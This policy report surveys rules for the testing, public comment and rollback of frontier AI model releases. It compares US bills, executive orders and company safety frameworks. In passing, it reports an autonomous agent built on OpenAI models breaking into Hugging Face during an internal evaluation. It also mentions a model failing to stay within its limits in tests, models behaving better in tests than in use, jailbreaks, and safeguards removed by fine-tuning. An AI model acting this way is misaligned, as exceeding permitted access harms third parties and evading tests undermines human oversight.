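# Testing periods, public comment and rollback rules for the release of AI models

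## What the three rules are and what they would govern

In the United States, the company that develops an AI model mostly decides whether, when and to whom to release it. The decision matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time, because a model that can repair a hospital's software may also be able to break into it. The heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, but it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

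A government that wanted more control over the release of AI models could write three rules. A testing period is a minimum time between a model being ready and its release, during which the developer or an outside body must test it. A comment period is a fixed time in which anyone may submit views on a published proposal to release a particular model. The deciding body must then consider those views. A reversal clause is a legal rule that sets out when, how and on whose authority to restrict or undo a release. It may require a rollback, which is the technical act of replacing a released model or update with an earlier version, or a milder step such as closing access to one group of users.

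The testing period is meant to find flaws before anyone outside the company encounters them. Public comment brings in knowledge that the developer and testers lack, such as what a water utility knows about its own control systems. It also gives the people who will live with the model a small part in the decision. The deciding body must consider their comments, but real consent would require something closer to a vote. The rollback rule limits the damage when testing and comment have missed something. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives the example of ChatGPT, whose users got around its safety measures within a day of the public launch, despite thorough testing.

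All three rules have precedents in other fields. Before a drug can be sold, its manufacturer must run trials and regulators must study the results. In administrative rulemaking, a US agency publishes a draft regulation, accepts written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it settles the text. A product recall retrieves goods that are found to be dangerous when they are already on the market.

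*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts the disaster that shaped much of the American system of drug approval and recall. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common strep drug after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the shipments, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

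Even before that, a 1906 act had given the government the power to inspect drugs on the market and remove them, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?*. But the government could not keep a drug off the market in the first place. The elixir is therefore a fair illustration of what a reversal power achieves alone, since the government did remove the drug, but too late for the first patients.

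### The path of a model from training to retirement

A model begins with a training run, a very large computation over text, code and other data. The run sets the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The three rules as defined above do not cover this stage, but *Certified Safe* would regulate it. Any training run above a large computing threshold would need a regulator's approval, based on a timeline, a forecast of the model's capabilities and verified security measures. One reason for starting so early is the risk of theft. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf with little danger that anyone will seize and use it. A dangerous model that a company decides not to release is still a file on the company's servers, and someone may steal it.

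Safety testing follows. The developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and adds safeguards such as trained refusals and filters on harmful requests. The testing period applies at this stage, but its starting point is hard to define because developers keep changing the model in response to the tests. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a range of outcomes from unrestricted release to no release. They think the right answer in many cases lies between the two, such as release after more training that makes the model more likely to avoid risky instructions. The released model then differs from the one the testers first examined, so the rule has to specify how much of the testing they must repeat.

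Developers often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. A rule that takes effect only at public release would not cover this internal deployment. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill would therefore seem not to cover the breach that prompted it.

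Developers next give chosen partners limited access, the first step of what they call a staged release. The drafter of a rule must decide at what point a model counts as released. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 sets that point early. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it directs agencies to build a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A comment period would fit better once limited access has begun, because commenters need at least a description of the model and its test results, and by then a few people outside the company will have used it.

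General release ends the testing and comment periods for that version. The reversal clause applies as soon as outsiders have access, and it depends on somebody noticing a problem. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) makes this point in arguing against reliance on laboratory tests, and cites the government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on why monitoring after release is important. Drug regulation gives some reason to keep hopes for such monitoring modest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

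Released models also keep changing. Developers retrain them, and customers fine-tune them (train them briefly on more data) or build software that gives them tools and lets them work through long tasks. Any of this can alter the risk. The Centre for Future Generations reports that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety mechanisms for as little as $200. A regulator who approved the original must therefore decide which changes make a new model and restart the testing period. Developers also eventually retire models, which affects rollback because a rollback requires an earlier version that the company has kept and can still run.

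### Why a hosted model can be withdrawn and an open-weight model cannot

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls or contracts for. Users send requests but never hold the parameters, so the developer can end their access by refusing the requests. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did this in 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to two of Anthropic's models stopped on June 12 because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access resumed the next day. Withdrawing a model this way stops further use through the developer's service, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model.

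Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page but can't reach the copies, and anyone who has a copy can fine-tune the safeguards away. The comparison with recall doesn't hold here, because the FDA was recovering a finite number of bottles, and every gallon it recovered was one that nobody would drink. A downloaded file can be copied easily, and the original stays where it was. A government could still punish companies that keep distributing or selling a banned model, which would probably reduce its use, but it couldn't reach copies on private computers.

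Nearly all the protection for open-weight models therefore has to come before release. This is a reason for a stricter or longer testing period, or for requiring developers to offer a model in hosted form first and publish the weights later. A hosted model's weights can also get out without the developer's consent. The Centre for Future Generations cites Meta's LLaMA, whose release Meta did not intend, and a stolen model would be just as hard to recover.

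### Testing a model and having the power to forbid it

A government body can have the authority to test a model without the authority to block its release. Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for regimes that combine the two. Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a later activity, such as selling a product, and uses the data to decide whether all or part of that activity may go ahead. Mandatory testing alone does not meet this definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to report certain test results to the government, but no approval depended on the results. The definition also excludes barriers to entry where the regulator's decision is not based on tests.

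The combination matters because each half strengthens the other. Firms follow the regulator's instructions on how to test because they need the results to get their products approved. A firm will also test more if it expects the regulator's standard to be higher than its own. A firm with more products on the way has reason to behave well over the current one, since a good reputation can speed up the next approval. All of these incentives weaken if the regulator can only advise.

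Some proposals require testing but don't let the tester block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluation runs past its deadline. How much such a rule constrains developers depends on how many staff CAISI has. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That seems too strong, because a test can reveal a flaw that the developer is glad to fix, and a bad result may embarrass a company into delaying release. But such a review does leave the final decision to the company when it disagrees with the tester.

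Approval power can also come from laws other than a release rule. The June order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, but CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic's June suspension. The power to do so came from export law rather than the testing framework.

*Certified Safe* argues that approval regulation would suit AI because few companies can afford to train frontier models, the development process is fairly standard, and requiring evidence narrows the gap between what developers know and what the government knows. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. Drug regulators know how to define liver damage and measure it across thousands of patients, but AI has no such established indicators of catastrophic risk, and a model may behave better in tests than in use. They regard this mismatch as perhaps the greatest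 obstacle, alongside the difficulty of enforcing the rules, though they think better tests and experience with lighter regulation might overcome it. Their objection applies to the testing period as much as to the veto, because more time helps only if the testers know what to look for.

### Whether any law or proposal combines all three

No known law contains these three rules. CNA reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, and the bills below were still proposals in early December. State laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam, in *United States*, describes a narrower approach in Connecticut, based on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

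The federal proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with two narrower bills and a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress.

| Proposal | Testing before release | Power to forbid release | Power to halt a model later | Described by |
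|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, for the Commerce Secretary | Emergency halting orders | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes; every covered release needs approval | Not described | Hashim and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes | Yes | Hashim and colleagues; The News International |
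| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency review of 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Partly; release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations, but may proceed if the review is late | Not described | MeriTalk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not described | Not described | Yes, for the Homeland Security Department | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's draft | By developers and independent evaluators | Through a federal court, for imminent and very grave risks | Through the same court | CNA |

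Several of these combine testing with some rollback power. None of the accounts mentions a public comment period for individual models, although bill summaries tend to leave out procedure and the full texts could include one. The closest provision is in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two original sponsors, has since revised. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes notice-and-comment rulemaking for the general requirements, such as what a developer's safety framework must contain. The public could comment on the standards for releasing models, but not on how they were applied to a particular model.

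Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would also involve outsiders, by giving them seats on company boards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet introduced as a bill, that would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released and reserve board seats at each company for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. They would see far more than someone submitting a public comment, but there would be only two of them, and they would sit inside the company.

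The proposals also fall far short of requiring years of testing. The only review in the table with a stated length lasts at most 60 days, the same time the FDA had to reject a new drug under the 1938 law. Congress raised that limit to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

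## How AI developers test, stage and withhold models now

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they do when they find them. The three most relevant here are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote them voluntarily, and all three follow roughly the same steps to decide whether to release a trained model.

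### From a capability threshold to a release decision

OpenAI starts by defining capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

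Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Its threshold for automated research is harder to measure. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. For the second test, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the speedup, and the trend must look likely to accelerate. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 9 times. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two years of progress into one, a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9).

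Developers then evaluate the model. OpenAI uses automated tests backed by more detailed reviews. The results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

On November 10 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the current version of the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,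 had calculated from Anthropic's unpublished August figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. A longer test of any one model would probably not have settled the question, because the answer depended largely on forecasts and on what counts as progress.

A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires them before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical misuse include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, with exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

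Company executives then sign off. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They need the approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, only if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

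Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, rather than with each release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. That analysis is due only at release, too late for outsiders to use it to influence the decision.

Google DeepMind uses different names for similar steps. In the September 2025 version of its framework, the company calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It runs early-warning evaluations meant to catch a model before it reaches one. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company extends this review to large-scale internal use.

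### What the frameworks promise about time, comment and withdrawal

Measured against the three rules, the frameworks offer little that a regulator could simply adopt.

| Developer | Minimum testing time | Outside comment before release | Duty to withdraw a released model | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | No public comment; selected reviewers assess some Risk Reports | None | The board, after consulting the Trust |
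| OpenAI | None | No public comment; outside experts at the company's discretion | No stated trigger | The company |
| Google DeepMind | None | No public comment; outside experts at the company's discretion | No stated trigger | The company |

Anthropic's external review is the nearest thing to a comment period. The company must obtain a review when a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish what they like except confidential material. They see a nearly unredacted report, which public commenters would not.

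But the review usually comes too late to affect the first decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers after its executives have approved it and within a week of giving it to the board. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, but has no general duty to respond to them. The company says it will try to move toward finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report. A government that wanted to build on this practice would have to move the review ahead of the release and require a written response.

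The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and that the extra time had improved the tests. It lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. Anthropic's rule set a maximum time between evaluations, whereas a testing period would set a minimum time before release. A minimum gives testers less reason to rush, provided that the developer hands over a finished model at the start.

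Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had something close to a rollback rule. The company promised to withdraw a released model and replace it with a less capable one if the model turned out to need stronger safeguards and neither those nor adequate temporary measures were possible. The current version, 3.4, contains no such promise. Companies do withdraw models without one, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025 and Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but users and regulators can't tell from Anthropic's current policy when it will withdraw a model.

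Companies also change these policies quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the changes were minor, and one gave the Trust more power over external review, but another reduced the number of employees who would see an unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and lists what changed, but the public has no formal chance to comment.

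OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its separate Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks should therefore specify which document they must follow.

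### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, ended that unconditional commitment.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, and if a careful one stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The company that stopped could also no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore split its policy into plans it expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet unilaterally.

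Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has or is about to have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both conditions require Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause in any other circumstances, but this does not commit it to doing so.

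In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, an Anthropic employee expects some people to be upset, but points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, a critic replies that Anthropic could have written the commitment as conditional if it had been so all along, and that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change.

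The critic's reading of the old text is the stronger one. An employee or customer who relied on the pledge would have expected the company to stop at the line, not to move it. But the defense is right that the pledge offered limited protection, since the company could always amend it. GovAI, an AI governance research group, takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

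OpenAI's framework already had a similar exception. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not raise overall risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This competition problem is the best argument for a government rule. If the same minimum applied to every developer, none would be at a disadvantage to domestic rivals for complying, although a foreign developer outside the rule might still gain.

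### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

In a staged release, a developer gives access to larger and larger groups and decides before each step whether to continue. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, on November 5.

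OpenAI spent the intervening months watching for misuse and working with outside researchers, and reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full-size model, two recent computer science graduates released their own version of it. OpenAI had withheld the weights for about six months before anyone else published an equivalent, and a longer delay would have achieved progressively less.

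OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages by model size, making a more capable model public each time. Developers of hosted models now mostly stage releases by user, giving the first group early, supervised access to the capable model.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access through a program called Project Glasswing to large companies and organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model.

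For a model like this, the restricted stage is both a testing period and a head start for defenders. Partners learn how the model behaves on real software, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and every flaw they repair makes a later general release less dangerous. The drawback is that the developer chooses who benefits. A small hospital or town water utility has no say in that choice and may depend on software that no partner is checking. Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the choices that cost Anthropic money, and thezvi accepts that the cost of those choices was substantial but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

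### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI moved quickly from warning about GPT-6 Astra to releasing it. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By August 18, after the Hugging Face breach and the Astra warning, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs.

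On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organizations two days later and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

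The rollout began 27 days after the public warning. OpenAI was already testing the model before the warning, but outsiders had only those 27 days to react to the possibility of a Critical model, and two days to react to the finding itself. A 30-day comment period starting with the finding would have delayed the release until October.

OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules while deciding whether a model could meet them, which is uncomfortable. The changes it has described make the rules stricter, but a company under more commercial pressure could loosen its rules at the same point without needing any outside body's approval.

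OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialized model that finds and exploits security flaws. On November 5 it gave the model to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It planned to extend access within weeks to every customer approved for its most advanced security program, and on launch day it gave all of them access to the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber.

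OpenAI also halted the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the company's limits in internal tests. The company stopped the release on September 28 because its researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back until the model could meet its safety standards.

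This is evidence that internal testing can stop the release of a commercially valuable model. But it happened in unusual conditions, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a release a year earlier. OpenAI has since tightened its process. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outside customers get it. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use in which the models operate tools. It says these requirements slow its releases, but the November post sets no minimum number of days for any stage.

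### How long outside testers get

Testers had about six months to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test some new models. It quoted a GPT-4 tester who recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. One tester's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that a test lasting days could miss what a longer one would find.

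That spring, METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release. It described its evaluation as relatively quick, with only simple software to help the model carry out tasks. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at most about five weeks before Anthropic launched the model on April 7.

These figures measure only how long testing lasts, which matters less than what testers can do in that time. A group with full access to a model, its reasoning and the staff who trained it may learn more in two weeks than a group sending questions through an ordinary account learns in two months. How closely the tested version matches the released one also matters.

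METR had much better access in its later work at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to the unredacted text, and thought the public version understated the acceleration, which readers of the public version alone could not have found.

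METR published that review on November 5, more than two months after the report. Anthropic had redacted so much of METR's wider analysis that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that others would find it harder to check. He defended the redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. A public comment period would run into the same conflict, because the details most useful to commenters may also be the ones a company has good reason to keep secret.

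Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. If this works, the length of testing before a release will matter less, because evaluators can follow a model throughout its development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a skeptical account, thezvi writes that the companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Thezvi accepts that the major laboratories test their models and use outside testers, but doubts that the tests constrain them.

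### The waiting periods of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve future ones. This was the first waiting period of a fixed length, and it applies to the company's own use of a model rather than to its release. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

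Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. The gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's practice fits the company's argument in February that one developer can't safely bear the full burden of caution alone. His recommendation also gives legislators a rough idea of what a developer might accept if the same rule bound its competitors.

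Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models too, and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. The delay gave it time to move technical staff to safety and security work. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the company's delays costly.

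Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic paused. It chose the terms itself and set a date that it can move earlier or later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time, alongside legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing for every frontier developer.

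## What governments already require at release

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave the decision to release a model with the company, and the law mostly does the same. As of December 2026, the US federal government asks for early access to some models but does not require it. The European Union and California make developers assess or disclose risks but let them release on their own schedule, as New York will from January 2027. China comes closest to requiring government approval before release, because officials must accept a company's filing before the public can use a chatbot or similar service.

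| Regime | Needed before release | Waiting time | Public say on a particular model | Power to order withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing; government access is voluntary | Access for up to 30 days | None | None in the order itself |
| CAISI agreements | Nothing by law; access by agreement | None fixed | None | None |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Testing, risk reduction and documentation | None | None | European Commission |
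| California and New York | A safety framework, and a report on the model by release | None | None | None |
| China | Security assessment and filing | No fixed limit on the whole process | None | Regulators can suspend a service |

### The 30-day review in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets out voluntary steps for AI developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer can first ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners. The government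 and the developer then choose those partners together.

The government can have access for at most 30 days, and a company that offers only a week still follows the process as written. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although several news accounts describe it as ending at public release. The order sets no length for the time between partner access and public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days or hardly longer at all. Because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen might never qualify.

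The order came close to being stricter. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that officials had also discussed making government approval mandatory. Trump was due to sign the order in late May but called off the ceremony, saying he disliked parts of the order and worried that it would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

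David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser who had objected to the earlier version, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer". He reasoned that developers could now comply without delaying a release, since the government's review could run alongside their own preparations. He added that lawyers had told him the order meant calendar days, not business days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the framework should apply only to models with a marked jump in cyber capability, not to every new version of an existing model.

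If Sacks is right, the review adds testers without extending the time for testing. That can still be useful, because the NSA knows things about attacking computer systems that a private company doesn't. But if officials found a serious flaw on day 25, the order would give them no power to require a fix or a delay, and the developer could still release the model on day 30 as planned.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An agency therefore can't base a permit system on that section, but Congress could still create one. Another clause preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those laws, on export controls, against two of Anthropic's models.

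### A framework that the public cannot read

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to turn this outline into a working framework. A White House official said the agencies had finished on time but would not describe the framework's contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies the framework was meant to cover, had given feedback on a draft. The public had no chance to comment on the framework.

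Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of their use. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single agency is responsible for it.

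Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A nearly finished model is likely to behave much like the one the public will get. But the developer has less time to change anything the reviewers find, and it may have already announced a release date and promised the model to customers.

The framework excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it should restrict such a model after release. This is backward from a safety point of view, because open-weight models can't be recalled and so have a greater need for checks before release. The administration may have wanted to avoid burdening smaller developers or discouraging American open models, but it has not published its reasons.

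Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because it may contain methods of attack and developers could train their models to do well on a published test. The case for keeping the procedure secret, such as who conducts the review and what happens to the results, is much weaker. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

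The White House had not published the framework by September 10. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for publication.

### How voluntary the review has been

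On June 26, before the framework existed, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. At first, only about 20 customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The public launch followed 13 days later, on July 9.

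OpenAI cooperated but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked having the government pick the customers. This distinction is useful for drafting release rules because testing a model requires only technical skill, while choosing its first users also lets officials decide which businesses get an advantage, and they can use that power to reward friends.

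OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the US government had forced Anthropic's two models offline. OpenAI probably took that into account, although it described the limited release as the strongest path to wider availability. Developers can legally decline the review, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that staying out of the voluntary framework could hurt their chances of winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

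Other developers have taken part too. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process productive. Both accounts come from the companies, and nobody has published what the reviewers found in either model, so it is unclear whether the process has changed any release. There would also be no public record if a company refused to take part or ignored a warning.

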